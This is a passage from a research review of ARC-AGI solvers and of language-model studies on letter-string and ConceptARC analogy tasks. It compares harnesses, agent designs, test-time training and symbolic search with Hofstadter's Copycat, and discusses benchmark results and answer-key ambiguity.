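These are the best results under each harness. The first used the "max" reasoning effort setting and the second used "high", but this difference doesn't explain the gap. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that the model scored 96.7 per cent in the Provider Adapter even with reasoning effort set to "none".

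Newer models show similar gaps. Faisal reports scores of 70.3 and 100 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 49.8 and 97.5 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score under the Standard harness, at 81.2 per cent.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had examined the same problem with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. A Chinese news report on that post, 凤凰网's *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026), describes two faults in the official harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had a record of its actions but not the reasons for them, and had to work out the game again each turn. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI fixed both faults, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3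 per cent, and the model wrote only a sixth as much text.

Astra's score depends on the model as well as the harness, although Constantin's title attributes it to the harness. Under the same Standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent.

### A program-writing agent, step by step

Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes a competition entry that uses Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open-source language model with 176 billion parameters, compressed to fit the contest's hardware. On ARC-AGI-2, the entry works like this:

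1. Several agents, each a separate session of the language model, work on a puzzle independently. Each has its own workspace.
2. Each agent writes programs that turn an input grid into an output grid, and tests them.
3. A "refiner" inspects the agents' solutions and revises the candidate outputs.

For the miniature puzzle at the start of this report, in which a coloured cell spreads along its row, an agent might write:

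```
def transform(grid):
    for row in grid:
        colours = [cell for cell in row if cell != 0]
        if colours:
            row[:] = [colours[0]] * len(row)
    return grid
```

This program reproduces both example outputs, and so would a program for the rival rule, "fill whichever outer row is nearest to the coloured cell". Running programs on the examples eliminates wrong rules with very little computation, but it cannot distinguish between two rules that both fit. The choice between them depends on which rule the language model is more likely to produce, much as the choice between *ijl* and *ijd* depends on which answer people find more natural.

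In the ARC-AGI-3 games, there are no examples to test a program on, so Frieder's agents have to run experiments:

1. An agent forms a hypothesis about the game's rules and tries a short batch of actions to test it.
2. It records the result in its files, which list confirmed rules, hypotheses it has ruled out, and scripts it can use again.
3. A long game can exceed the amount of text the model can take in at once. The files remain available, so the agent doesn't have to start over.

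The model's weights do not change during a game, so everything the agent learns is in its files or the current conversation. Frieder's best submissions scored 87.22 on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56 on ARC-AGI-3 on the competition's public leaderboards, which use different puzzles from the final private ranking. Frieder attributes the results to many complementary design and training choices rather than any single component.

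Other agents make the search for a description more explicit. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) divide the work into two problems in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. The agent first decides which parts of the grid are objects and which of their properties matter. It then works out how actions change those objects and writes the rule as a program. If the program's predictions fail, the agent can revise either its description of the objects or the rule. *Retrodict*, an agent by Ryan Brown listed on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, takes no further actions until its proposed rule explains the whole recorded history of the game.

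These two systems score 99 and 99.9 per cent, but on public games that their designers could study in advance. Zeng and colleagues also used a stronger model to rerun the games on which their system had scored below 80, and kept the higher score.

An agent of this kind can be fairly simple. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) describes a single agent with 50 lines of instructions that replaces a team of six specialised agents, which needed 1,821 lines of instructions and a separate 4,690-line program. The single agent has to attach a prediction to every batch of actions. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it scored 85.1 per cent on the public games, while the same model scored 13.3 per cent in ARC Prize's own test.

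### Training a network on the test puzzles

A different approach trains a neural network on the puzzles it has to solve. Each puzzle comes with a few complete examples, and the network can learn from these without seeing the test answer. NVARC, the 2025 winner, adapted a language model with 4 billion parameters, as NVIDIA reports. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, starts from an untrained network:

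1. The program turns each pair of grids into one long sequence, with the input first and the output after it.
2. It gives each puzzle its own list of numbers, which it adds to the network's input. These numbers let one network follow a different rule for each puzzle.
3. It trains the network to predict the next item in each sequence. The training material includes about a thousand puzzles, among them the example pairs of the puzzles it will have to solve. Training adjusts both the network and the numbers for each puzzle.
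4. It gives the network a test input with that puzzle's numbers, and the network writes the output.

Training took an hour and a half on one graphics card. The network solved 44 per cent of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 but 7 per cent of those in ARC-AGI-2. According to Faisal, a network of 76 million parameters trained from scratch had scored 35.69 per cent on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard by December 2026.

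What the network learns about a puzzle is spread over its weights and that puzzle's list of numbers, rather than written as an explicit rule. Puzzles with related rules might end up with similar numbers, which would be a learned counterpart to the distances in Copycat's Slipnet. One could check this by comparing the numbers for puzzles that people consider alike.

### Searching without a network

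AlexNot, by contrast, has no neural network. Case and Danger built it to find out how far a purely symbolic program could get (*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*). Its evolutionary search makes random changes to candidate programs and keeps the better ones. Hand-written pattern-matchers for basic ideas such as movement and counting guide the search towards promising programs.

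AlexNot prefers the program that compresses the examples best. Here is a simplified version of that measure:

total length = length of the program + length of the corrections it needs

For the miniature puzzle, suppose the program's language has 32 instructions, so each takes 5 bits to write. A cell can be any of ten colours, so its colour takes about 3.3 bits. A correction gives both the cell's position and its colour, which together take about 6.5 bits.

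| Program | Program length | Corrections | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store both example outputs, cell by cell | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Leave the grid unchanged (1 instruction) | 5 | 26 | 31 |
| Fill the outer row nearest to the coloured cell (5 instructions) | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| Spread the coloured cell along its row (3 instructions) | 15 | 0 | 15 |

The intended rule wins because it is the shortest, but a rule's length depends on which instructions the designers provided. If the language had a single instruction for "the nearest outer row", the rival rule might take only two instructions, or 10 bits, and would win instead. The choice of instructions therefore builds in a preference for some descriptions over others, as the hand-set conceptual depths do in Copycat.

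AlexNot scored 13.33 per cent on the ARC-AGI-2 public set, equivalent to 16 of its 120 puzzles. Each puzzle took 30 seconds of ordinary processor time and cost $0.000035. Case and Danger combined it with NVARC's network, and the combined system scored 31.53 per cent on the competition leaderboard.

A fixed way of dividing the grid into objects can make a simple rule hard to express. If two green cells touch only at a corner, they can count as one object or two, and a rule such as "move each object to the right" may work under only one of these readings. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (Favole, Squillero and colleagues, 2026) describes FairlySymbolic, another evolutionary solver, which changes its description of the grid during the search. Each candidate solution has three parts: a parser that turns the grid into objects and relations, a program that changes them, and a projector that draws the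 result. All three evolve together, so a poor score can lead the search to a different program or a different description of the grid.

### A comparison with Copycat, part by part

None of these ARC solvers is known to have been influenced by Copycat. The documented case of influence is ConceptSIR, which its designers tested on other grid puzzles. When the ARC solvers' designers name an inspiration, they cite other sources. Zeng and colleagues took the name of their system, Schema, from Kant, and Favole and colleagues rely on a theory of the basic knowledge that infants have.

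Case and Danger credit Global Workspace Theory, Bernard Baars's account of the mind as many specialised processes that share one central memory. Baars drew partly on blackboard systems such as Hearsay II, which also influenced Copycat. This shared influence may explain why AlexNot resembles Copycat.

In the table, "convergence" means a similar solution without a known debt:

| Part of Copycat | Program-writing agents | Networks trained on the puzzles | Symbolic search |
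|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts written by hand | Absent: a language model supplies them | Absent: the network learns them | Convergence: designers write the basic ones |
| Workspace | Convergence: files, programs and test results | Absent as a separate part | Convergence: a pool of candidate programs |
| Competing structures | Convergence: competing programs | Absent as a separate part | Convergence: competing programs |
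| Temperature | Absent | Absent | Partial convergence: random changes with a preference for better programs |
| New description after a failure | Convergence: agents revise their rules, and in Schema also the objects | Absent as a separate step | Convergence in FairlySymbolic |

The agents' memory resembles Metacat's more than Copycat's. Frieder's file of ruled-out hypotheses helps an agent avoid repeating its failures, just as Metacat's record of its own run helped Metacat avoid repeating its own. Copycat has no such record, and GPT-5.6 Sol had only a partial one under the old harness.

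A shared memory can also help several agents work together. Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) gave agents without fixed roles a common directory for their findings in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*. On ARC-AGI-3, a team did as well as four times as many agents working separately, and the advantage grew with the size of the team. Independent agents could do better when computing power was limited or when there was no clear measure of progress. Copycat's codelets similarly depend on a shared Workspace, but each codelet does far less than an agent.

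Copycat keeps one interpretation and lets small structures compete to be part of it, whereas most of these solvers compare complete programs. Comparing complete programs makes it easy to run many attempts in parallel but, as with ConceptSIR, harder to keep the good part of a failed one. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) describes its agent's exploration and its comparison of alternative hypotheses as weak points.

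Temperature has no real counterpart in the program-writing agents. Language models have a setting called temperature that controls how randomly they choose words, but a user or company usually sets it to a fixed number, and it does not rise when the model's account of a puzzle stops making sense. An agent gets a comparable signal from failed tests, which show exactly which cells are wrong. Copycat had to rely on the coherence of its own description because letter-string problems have no such test.

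FairlySymbolic comes closest to Copycat in how it finds a new description. Favole and colleagues evolve the parser together with the program, for a reason that resembles Hofstadter's group's objection to ready-made descriptions. But their search changes descriptions by random variation and selection, whereas in Copycat's *xyz* run the failure directed attention to what needed a new description.

### Do the scores refute the thesis?

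One could argue that Hofstadter's group was wrong to treat fluid concepts as essential to abstraction, because programs without a Slipnet or codelets now solve over 90 per cent of a hard set of abstraction puzzles.

This fails as an argument about human minds, because a machine need not solve a puzzle the way people do. ARC Prize found, for example, that GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels.

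The ARC results refute the claim that a machine needs an architecture like Copycat's to solve abstraction puzzles, at least for puzzles with exact answers. The broader claim, that a machine needs some ability to make analogies, is harder to test because the best-documented high-scoring systems rely on a language model to propose the rules. Running a proposed rule as a program shows whether it fits the examples, but not how the model came up with it. The model may have recognised a resemblance to something in its training data, which Hofstadter would call an analogy.

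AlexNot is a better test because it has no language model in which analogy-making could be hidden. Its score of 13.33 per cent shows that explicit search can solve some of these puzzles, but it is far below the best scores. In a hybrid system described by Favole and colleagues, a language model first wrote programs for 60 public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and solved 2. A genetic search then started from those programs and solved 4 more without further help from the model. Both parts contributed, but six solved puzzles are too few to show much about their relative importance.

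### Do they confirm it?

One could draw the opposite conclusion from the table. Designers who were not following Copycat arrived at a shared memory, competing hypotheses and new descriptions after a failure, so perhaps Hofstadter's group had found what abstraction requires.

These features are too common to support that conclusion. A programmer fixing a bug also keeps notes, considers several causes and looks at the problem differently when the first idea fails. Zeng and colleagues compare their agent to a physicist for the same reason. Any theory of problem-solving by trial and error would predict these features, even one that gives analogy no special role. The features that distinguish Copycat are its temperature, its tiny codelets and the way one slippage makes others easier, and the high-scoring systems do not appear to need them.

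The group's definition of analogy-making is also too broad. It covers any system that applies the change in the example pairs to the test grid, however it works internally, so such a system's success cannot show that analogy is a better basis for reasoning than something else.

One could test the group's claim that finding the right description is most of the work by fixing FairlySymbolic's parser at its best single setting, giving the search the same computing time, and counting how many fewer puzzles it solves. A large drop would support the claim for grid puzzles, while a small one would suggest that a good fixed description is enough. The same experiment on a program-writing agent would be harder to interpret, because the language model could still change its description of the grid without writing it down.

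## Language models on letter-string problems

Letter-string problems are plain text, so researchers can give them to a language model without the software that surrounds it in an ARC solver. Psychologists began doing this in 2022, and their first results started a dispute about whether the models reason by analogy or repeat patterns from their training text.

### GPT-3 against university students

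Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, compared GPT-3, then one of OpenAI's newest models, with undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles. GPT-3 solved the problems "zero-shot", which means without worked examples or any training on the task. The letter-string problems used six kinds of change, and most later studies kept them:

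| Change | Example | Target | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the sequence | *abcd* → *abcde* | *ijkl* | *ijklm* |
| Successor | *abcd* → *abce* | *ijkl* | *ijkm* |
| Predecessor | *bcde* → *acde* | *ijkl* | *hjkl* |
| Remove a repeated letter | *abbcde* → *abcde* | *ijkklm* | *ijklm* |
| Fix the sequence | *abcwe* → *abcde* | *ijkxm* | *ijklm* |
| Sort | *adcbe* → *abcde* | *ilkjm* | *ijklm* |

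In the harder problems, the target also differed from the example in some other way. Its letters might be doubled, in reverse order, or each followed by an *x*. Webb and colleagues call each such difference a generalization, because the solver has to extend the rule to cover it.

GPT-3 did better on average than the 57 students who took this test. The odds ratio was 1.76, so on a problem that a student had a 50 per cent chance of solving, GPT-3 would have had about a 64 per cent chance. GPT-3 and the students also tended to do worse on the same kinds of problem (correlation 0.7).

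A second test used "digit matrices", three-by-three grids of digits in which the solver has to fill in the last cell. GPT-3 again beat the students (40 this time), with an odds ratio of 1.88 when both had to write the answer themselves. Webb and colleagues had invented this format for the study, so it could not have been in GPT-3's training data. De Varda, Saponaro and Marelli (2025) later confirmed the matrix result with Mixtral-8x7B, a model whose weights are public.

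GPT-3 also did well on problems that apply a change in a letter string to a series of words. For example, if *abc* changes to *abd*, then *cold cool warm* should change to *cold cool hot*. Copycat cannot attempt these problems, just as it could not attempt the planet puzzle that Gentner's group used to criticize it.

Webb and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 had developed an ability to reason by analogy from training on text. They also reported that its scores depended somewhat on how they worded the problem, and that students were clearly better than GPT-3 at identifying which of two stories was analogous to a third.

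### Shuffled alphabets

Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, objected that websites discuss letter-string problems, so GPT-3 might have met similar ones in training. They tested this with a method from *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), which takes a familiar task and changes its usual conditions, for instance by asking for sums in base 9. A model with a general procedure should do about as well as before, while a model that relies on familiar examples should do worse. For letter strings, Hodel and West changed the order of the alphabet:

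```
xylkwbfztnjrqahvgmuopdicse
```

They also widened the spacing in some problems, so that a letter moves two places instead of one. Here is a successor problem with both changes. If *qahv* changes to *qahm*, what does *kwbf* change to?

1. Only the last letter of *qahv* changes, from *v* to *m*.
2. In the new alphabet, *v* is followed by *g* and then *m*, so the last letter has moved two places forward.
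3. The last letter of *kwbf* is *f*, which is followed by *z* and then *t*.
4. The answer is *kwbt*.

On problems with both modifications, GPT-3 solved fewer than one in ten for four of the six kinds of transformation. Its accuracy stayed roughly the same only for removing a repeated letter and sorting, which don't require the solver to supply a new letter. The 121 students Hodel and West tested did about as well on these problems as on the normal alphabet. One of the original authors had expected the modified problems to be much harder for people too.

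Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell, Copycat's co-designer, ran a more systematic test in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning* (2024). They made 28 alphabets with between 2 and 20 letters out of place, and two more out of symbols. Across all the alphabets, including the normal one, 136 people averaged 75.3 per cent, GPT-3 48.8, GPT-4 45.2 and GPT-3.5 35.0. People's scores hardly changed from one alphabet to another, but the models' scores fell as the alphabet became less familiar and fell again with symbols.

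The gap between people and GPT-4 was smaller on harder problems. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Lewis and Mitchell added generalizations to the problems. People scored 35.8 per cent and GPT-4 scored 27.1 per cent on problems with one generalization, compared with 26.0 and 19.5 per cent on problems with three.

Unfamiliar symbols alone did not cause the models' difficulties. When Lewis and Mitchell replaced the digits in the matrices with symbols, GPT-4 scored 79 per cent, compared with 81 per cent with digits. However, they had to leave out the matrices in which digits count up or down, because the symbols had no order. GPT-4's score fell to 48 per cent when the empty cell could be anywhere in the grid instead of always last, while people scored 77 per cent. Continuing a pattern may be easier than filling a gap in one for a model that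 writes text from left to right.

Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?*, brought in 42 children aged seven to nine, along with 62 adults and four newer models. Everyone solved five short problems in the Latin alphabet, then the same five in the Greek alphabet and in a list of symbols. The table gives the percentage of expected answers:

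| Solver | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88 | 91 | 89 |
| Children | 62 | 66 | 67 |
| GPT-4o | 85 | 63 | 48 |
| Claude 3.5 | 68 | 62 | 46 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79 | 74 | 27 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60 | 39 | 14 |

Three of the four models did about as well as the children or better on problems in the Latin alphabet, but all four did worse than the children on problems with symbols. This is evidence that the models had not learned "successor" as a concept that applies to any ordered list.

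### Was counting the obstacle?

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, offered a different explanation. To solve a problem in a shuffled alphabet, they argued, one has to turn letters into positions in a list. That takes counting, which language models were known to be bad at. They therefore gave GPT-4 a tool for writing and running code, and tested it on Hodel and West's alphabet:

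| Condition | Result |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 answers directly | 21.7% |
| GPT-4 reasons in words first | Better than answering directly, but worse than people |
| GPT-4 has the code tool but must not use it | 22.5% |
| GPT-4 has the code tool and may use it | About the same as people |

On the *kwbf* problem, GPT-4 wrote a program that looked up the positions of the letters, counting from zero. The program converted *qahv* to 12, 13, 14, 15 and *qahm* to 12, 13, 14, 17. GPT-4 identified the increase of two in the last number, applied the same increase to *f* and got *t*. Nobody had instructed it to use code or told it that positions mattered.

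The third row of the table is good evidence that running code caused the improvement, since the same system without code execution did no better than plain GPT-4. GPT-4 with code scored about the same as people, but this was not a high score. It got 50 of 120 problems wrong, according to the errors that Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) listed in an earlier version of the paper. Nine of these errors were on the ten problems about extending a sequence at the wider spacing. In those nine, GPT-4 did not use code to measure the spacing and wrongly assumed it was one.

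Lewis and Mitchell reject the premise that the problems require counting. A solver can find the letter after *f* in a shuffled alphabet without knowing that *f* is seventh, just by understanding "successor" and applying it to the list on the page. The shuffled alphabets were meant to test this ability. Lewis and Mitchell also point out that Hofstadter and Mitchell had deliberately kept arithmetic out of the letter-string domain.

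Their own checks partly support them. When asked directly, GPT-4 correctly named the next letter in a shuffled alphabet at least 99 per cent of the time and the previous letter at least 93 per cent of the time. Stevenson and colleagues similarly found that Claude 3.5 could name a letter's neighbours about equally well in all three alphabets, yet its score on the analogies fell from 68 per cent to 46 per cent.

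But the problems require more than naming the next letter. In the *kwbf* problem, the solver first has to work out how *v* and *m* are related. When Webb and colleagues asked GPT-4 how far apart two letters were in the shuffled alphabet, for distances of up to two places in either direction, it was right only 10.8 per cent of the time. So GPT-4 could follow the order of the list when asked to, but could not reliably recognise a relation that depended on it.

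The code experiment locates GPT-4's difficulty quite well, but whether that failure counts against its ability to make analogies depends on the older dispute between Hofstadter's group and Gentner's. Webb and colleagues describe counting as an auxiliary task that produces "the inputs to analogical reasoning". This assumes that finding the relations and mapping them are separate steps, as they are in the Structure-Mapping Engine. If Hofstadter's group is right that finding the relations is the main part of making an analogy, then a solver that cannot work out how *v* relates to *m* has failed at that part.

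Webb and colleagues also argue that turning strange letters into familiar numbers is a human way of solving problems, since people often understand something new by mapping it onto something they know. This is a fair point about the system as a whole, which made the conversion itself, but it is a weaker defence of the original claim, which was about GPT-3 answering without tools.

Copycat could not have attempted the problems with shuffled alphabets, because its alphabet is part of the Slipnet and someone would have to rewrite the links between letters for every new order. These problems test whether a solver can pick up a new order on the spot, a useful ability that Copycat's designers did not try to model.

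### Models that reason at length

Until 2025, most of these tests made the model answer immediately. Hodel and West limited GPT-3's answers to 20 tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes), and Stevenson and colleagues limited their models' answers to 10. A person taking the same test could look back at the alphabet as often as they liked. Newer models can do something similar by writing out intermediate steps before they answer.

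Long, Xu and Parhi (2026), in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, tested five such models. They reused the shuffled-alphabet problems from Webb and colleagues' reply, with 600 at each spacing:

| Solver | Letters one place apart | Letters two places apart |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 99.17% | 97.33% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.50% | 85.33% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.67% | 76.00% |
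| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.33% | 62.67% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.67% | 29.50% |
| People, from the earlier study | | 51.5% |

GPT-5.4, which is no longer OpenAI's strongest model, scored 99 per cent on problems with a shuffled alphabet. The critics had proposed that a system with a general ability should do about as well on a shuffled alphabet as on the normal one. Long and colleagues did not test the normal alphabet, but GPT-5.4 could not have scored much higher on it. The model therefore passes the critics' test, and the conclusion that language models in general cannot transfer "successor" to a new order no longer holds.

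The result fits Webb and colleagues' account of the obstacle, since a model that writes out its steps can find each letter's position one at a time. But the extra text is probably not the whole explanation for GPT-5.4's success, because GPT-4 had also reasoned in words and gained only modestly. GPT-5.4 was also trained differently, and even at low effort it scored 89.33 per cent at the narrower spacing. The result does not show that Webb and colleagues were right about GPT-3 in 2022. GPT-3 failed on the shuffled alphabet, and a later model's success does not change how GPT-3 solved its problems.

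Long and colleagues do not state whether the models could run code. If the models could, their results should be compared with those of GPT-4 using its code tool. If not, the models can work without a tool that GPT-4 needed.

People find the problems harder when the letters are two places apart, so a drop in a model's score is not by itself a sign of shallow reasoning. But GLM-5.3 loses half its score and ends up well below people, while Qwen3.8-27B, which started only slightly ahead of it, loses less than 2 points. The size of GLM-5.3's drop looks more like the brittleness that the critics described.

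Hodel and West shuffled the alphabet so that no model could have seen it, but their problems have been online since 2023, and Webb and colleagues later published GPT-4's full answers to a sample. Newer models may have trained on this material. That probably does not explain GPT-5.4's score, because remembered answers should not depend on reasoning effort, and the other models could have learned them too. Testing the models on a newly shuffled alphabet would remove the doubt with little effort. Webb and colleagues ran that check on GPT-4 with code in 2024, and the scores hardly changed.

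Reasoning at length changes what the two sides are arguing about. Both had agreed that the most interesting case was a model answering a new problem from a simple prompt, because they saw this as closest to how people deal with the unfamiliar. Long and colleagues found that the best models can solve the problem when given time. Whether a model can see the analogy without writing anything down is a separate question. Hofstadter regards analogy-making as a kind of perception, so that ability matters more to him, although Copycat itself takes hundreds of small steps to find an answer.

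### When a wrong answer follows a good rule

All these studies count one answer per problem as correct. Webb and colleagues chose the expected answers by their own judgement, and their critics used the same answers so that scores could be compared. Hodel and West note Mitchell's objection that the word "accuracy" makes little sense for puzzles without a single right answer.

One of Webb and colleagues' sorting problems has more than one answer that fits the example, but the answer key accepts only one. In Hodel and West's alphabet, *xklyw* changes to *xylkw*, and the solver must change *hrqaj* in the same way. The expected answer is *jrqah*, which puts the letters in that alphabet's order. Swapping the second and fourth letters also turns *xklyw* into *xylkw*, but that rule gives *haqrj*.

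In samples of errors, Lewis and Mitchell found that 38.59 per cent of people's wrong answers followed a valid alternative rule, compared with 22 per cent of GPT-4's and 5.81 per cent of GPT-3's. With the code tool, GPT-4's share rose to 38 per cent, about the same as people's. Webb and colleagues see this as a further sign that the tool made GPT-4 more human-like.

Ambiguity about the rule most affects the problems about fixing a sequence. If *abcwe* changes to *abcde*, then *ijkxm* should become *ijklm*, but "replace the fourth letter by *d*" also fits and gives *ijkdm*. In the 2024 version of the reply, GPT-4 with code got all 20 of these problems wrong according to the answer key, but 16 of its answers followed a valid alternative rule.

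In the 2026 results, problems that require fixing a sequence account for 52 of Kimi-K3's 88 errors and 97 of Qwen3.8-27B's 224 at the wider spacing. Long and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it matched the key exactly, and they did not sort the errors by type. Some of these answers may therefore be reasonable readings of the example, or they may simply be mistakes, and one would have to examine the answers to tell.

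The same doubt applies to people's average score of 36 per cent on problems with one generalization. These problems most resemble Copycat's, on which people often disagree. A test that accepts only *kjh* as the answer to *kji*, for example, would count *kjj* as an error. Lewis and Mitchell's analysis of errors covers only the problems without generalizations, so it cannot show how much of the low score comes from disagreement with the answer key.

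### What these tests leave out of Copycat's problems

Slippage was central to Copycat's design, but most of the shuffled-alphabet problems do not require it. The same rule applies to the example and the target, as it does with *abc* and *ijk*, and the problems are difficult because the alphabet's order is unfamiliar. A system could get a perfect score on them without any sense that *wyz* is a better answer to the *xyz* problem than *dyz*.

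Stevenson and colleagues provide the closest evidence about preferences. They counted how often each solver used a literal rule, such as changing *gh* to *gc* because *ab* changes to *ac*. Neither the adults nor the children gave literal answers, but 5 per cent of Claude 3.5's answers were literal, as were 8 per cent of Llama's, 13 per cent of GPT-4o's and 21 per cent of Gemma's. The models may be more literal-minded than people, or they may use a literal rule because it is the easiest option when they cannot work out which character comes next in an unfamiliar alphabet. The figures combine all three alphabets, so separate figures for the Latin alphabet would help to tell these explanations apart.

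None of the studies discussed here reports how often a model gives each possible answer to a problem like *xyz*, or how highly it rates the alternatives. Their methods could not have shown this, since most set the model's temperature to zero, which makes it give nearly the same answer every time.

Asking a model about *xyz* would prove little, because Hofstadter and Mitchell's discussions of *wyz* are widely available and the model may know which answer they preferred. A shuffled alphabet would be more useful here than in the tests of accuracy. In Hodel and West's order, the first letters are *x*, *y*, *l*, *k* and the last are *i*, *c*, *s*, *e*, so the problem becomes "If *xyl* changes to *xyk*, what does *cse* change to?" Like *z* in the normal alphabet, *e* has no successor. The answer *wyz* corresponds to *ise*, and the more literal *xyd* to *csk*.

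Researchers could give a set of such problems to a few hundred people and run a model several hundred times on each problem, at a temperature that lets its answers vary. The people and the model could then rate a list of possible answers, including ones they had not thought of. Based on its scores, GPT-5.4 would probably understand why *ise* works, but the scores don't show how often it would choose *ise* over *csk*, or whether it would agree with people about which is better.

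## Testing whether a solver has the concept or only the answer

A correct answer to an ARC puzzle does not reveal which rule the solver used. In this miniature puzzle, each input is a single row, and the digits stand for colours:

```
First pair      Second pair         Test A        Test B

1 2 3 → 2       5 5 8 5 5 → 8       4 6 9 → ?     6 2 9 → ?
```

The intended abstraction is "keep the colour in the middle", which gives 6 for test A and 2 for test B. A stranger rule also fits both examples: "Choose the least common colour, or if several tie, the one with the second-smallest number." This shortcut gives 6 for both tests, so it passes test A and fails test B. It depends on the order of the digits, which are only labels, so a person looking at coloured squares could not use it.

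Claude Sonnet 4 stated this shortcut for a puzzle about the middle colour, and its answer was correct. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2026) use the case to illustrate psychology's distinction between performance, which is what a subject does on a test, and competence, the general ability the test is supposed to measure.

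### Thirty tests of each concept

Arseny Moskvichev, Victor Odouard and Mitchell published ConceptARC in 2023 to make this kind of shortcut easier to detect. It has 16 groups of tasks, each built around one simple concept, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". Each group has ten tasks with three test grids each, for a total of 480 tests. The designers meant the tasks to be easy for people, and varied the objects, the layout and how abstractly the concept appears.

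An ordinary ARC puzzle may combine several concepts, so a failure does not show which one the solver lacks. In ConceptARC, a solver that understands "inside" should pass most of the 30 tests in that group, while a shortcut that depends on one layout should fail when the layout changes. The results for OpenAI's o3, which read the grids as numbers and could run Python code, show how much a total can hide:

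| Concept | o3 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the centre | 93% | 84% |
| Counting | 80% | 61% |
| Telling top from bottom in overlapping shapes | 53% | 70% |
| Cleaning up a disturbed pattern | 47% | 89% |
| All 16 concepts | 76% | 73% |

People and o3 score nearly the same overall, but people are almost twice as good at cleaning up patterns. This does not prove that o3 lacks the concept. A clean-up task requires copying most of a large grid, while a counting task often needs only a short row. Beger and colleagues suggest that models have trouble producing complex grids.

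Models that did not reason at length before answering scored much lower, though their scores are now mainly of historical interest. GPT-4o solved 14.6 per cent of the tests presented as text, and Llama 4 Scout solved 6.7 per cent.

### Asking models to state their rules

Beger and colleagues asked o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to produce an output grid and state the rule behind it in plain language. They sorted the rules by hand into three classes: rules that match the intended abstraction, unintended rules that still fit the examples, and rules that do not fit the examples. A second member of the team reviewed each decision. When four members independently sorted a sample of 192 rules, any two of them agreed on about 85 per cent.

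For comparison, they used rules that people had written for the original ConceptARC study. The table covers models that read the grids as text and could run Python. The last three columns are percentages of the correct answers:

| Solver | Correct grids | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Rule that does not fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% |
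| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% |
| People | 73.0% | 91.1% | 3.9% | 5.0% |

About 27 per cent of o3's correct answers came with a rule other than the intended one, compared with 9 per cent of people's. If an answer counts only when the grid is correct and the rule is the intended one, o3's score drops to 55 per cent and people's to about 67 per cent, so o3 loses its small lead.

The human figures leave out the 19 per cent of rules that were missing or too unclear to classify. If people had used a shortcut in all of those cases, the human share would be 26 per cent, almost the same as o3's. That is unlikely, but the omission makes the size of the gap uncertain.

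In a task about "above and below", o3 used an unintended rule, choosing which cells to recolour by comparing the colours' code numbers. In a task about overlapping shapes, Claude used another, picking out the bottom shape by finding the colour that filled the smallest share of its bounding box. Some tasks have only two plausible outputs, so a solver with the wrong rule can be right about half the time.

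When Beger and colleagues ran each model three times on 48 of the tests, the model gave the same class of rule all three times on only 54 to 56 per cent of them. Across all its runs with text, o3 found the intended rule at least once for 86 per cent of the 480 tests. It could therefore usually find the intended abstraction, but did not reliably choose it over other rules that fit.

### The same puzzles as pictures

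People in the original study saw coloured grids. When the models received pictures too, o3's score fell from 75.6 to 29.2 per cent, Claude's from 55.0 to 6.9 and Gemini's from 60.4 to 5.8. At the same reasoning effort but without Python, none reached 6 per cent.

On the picture tests, the scores understate what the models had worked out. o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0 per cent of them. Gemini did so for 23.5 per cent, about four times its share of correct grids. In their grids, the models often got the size wrong, put an object slightly out of place or gave a colour the wrong number. Switching from text to pictures lowered o3's share of correct grids by 46 percentage points, but its share of intended rules by only about 17.

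Hofstadter's group would call a miscounted row a failure of low-level perception, which is different from failing to see what matters in a puzzle. Asking the solver to state the rule helps distinguish the two failures.

### Ten tests of every rule

A solver could still get three test grids right by luck. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) describes a generator that builds a task from a layout, a selector that picks out objects and an action that changes them. For example, the layout might be a rectangle with small red marks in and around it. The selector "inside the rectangle" and the action "turn green" make a task about inside and outside. A selector for objects above some other object would make it a task about above and below.

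The team generated 1,600 new tasks, 100 for each of the 16 concepts, and reviewed them all by hand. Each task has three examples and ten tests. They gave the tasks to eight language models with publicly available weights. The best, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63 per cent of the tests. It solved at least one of the ten tests in 93 per cent of the tasks, but all ten in only 23 per cent.

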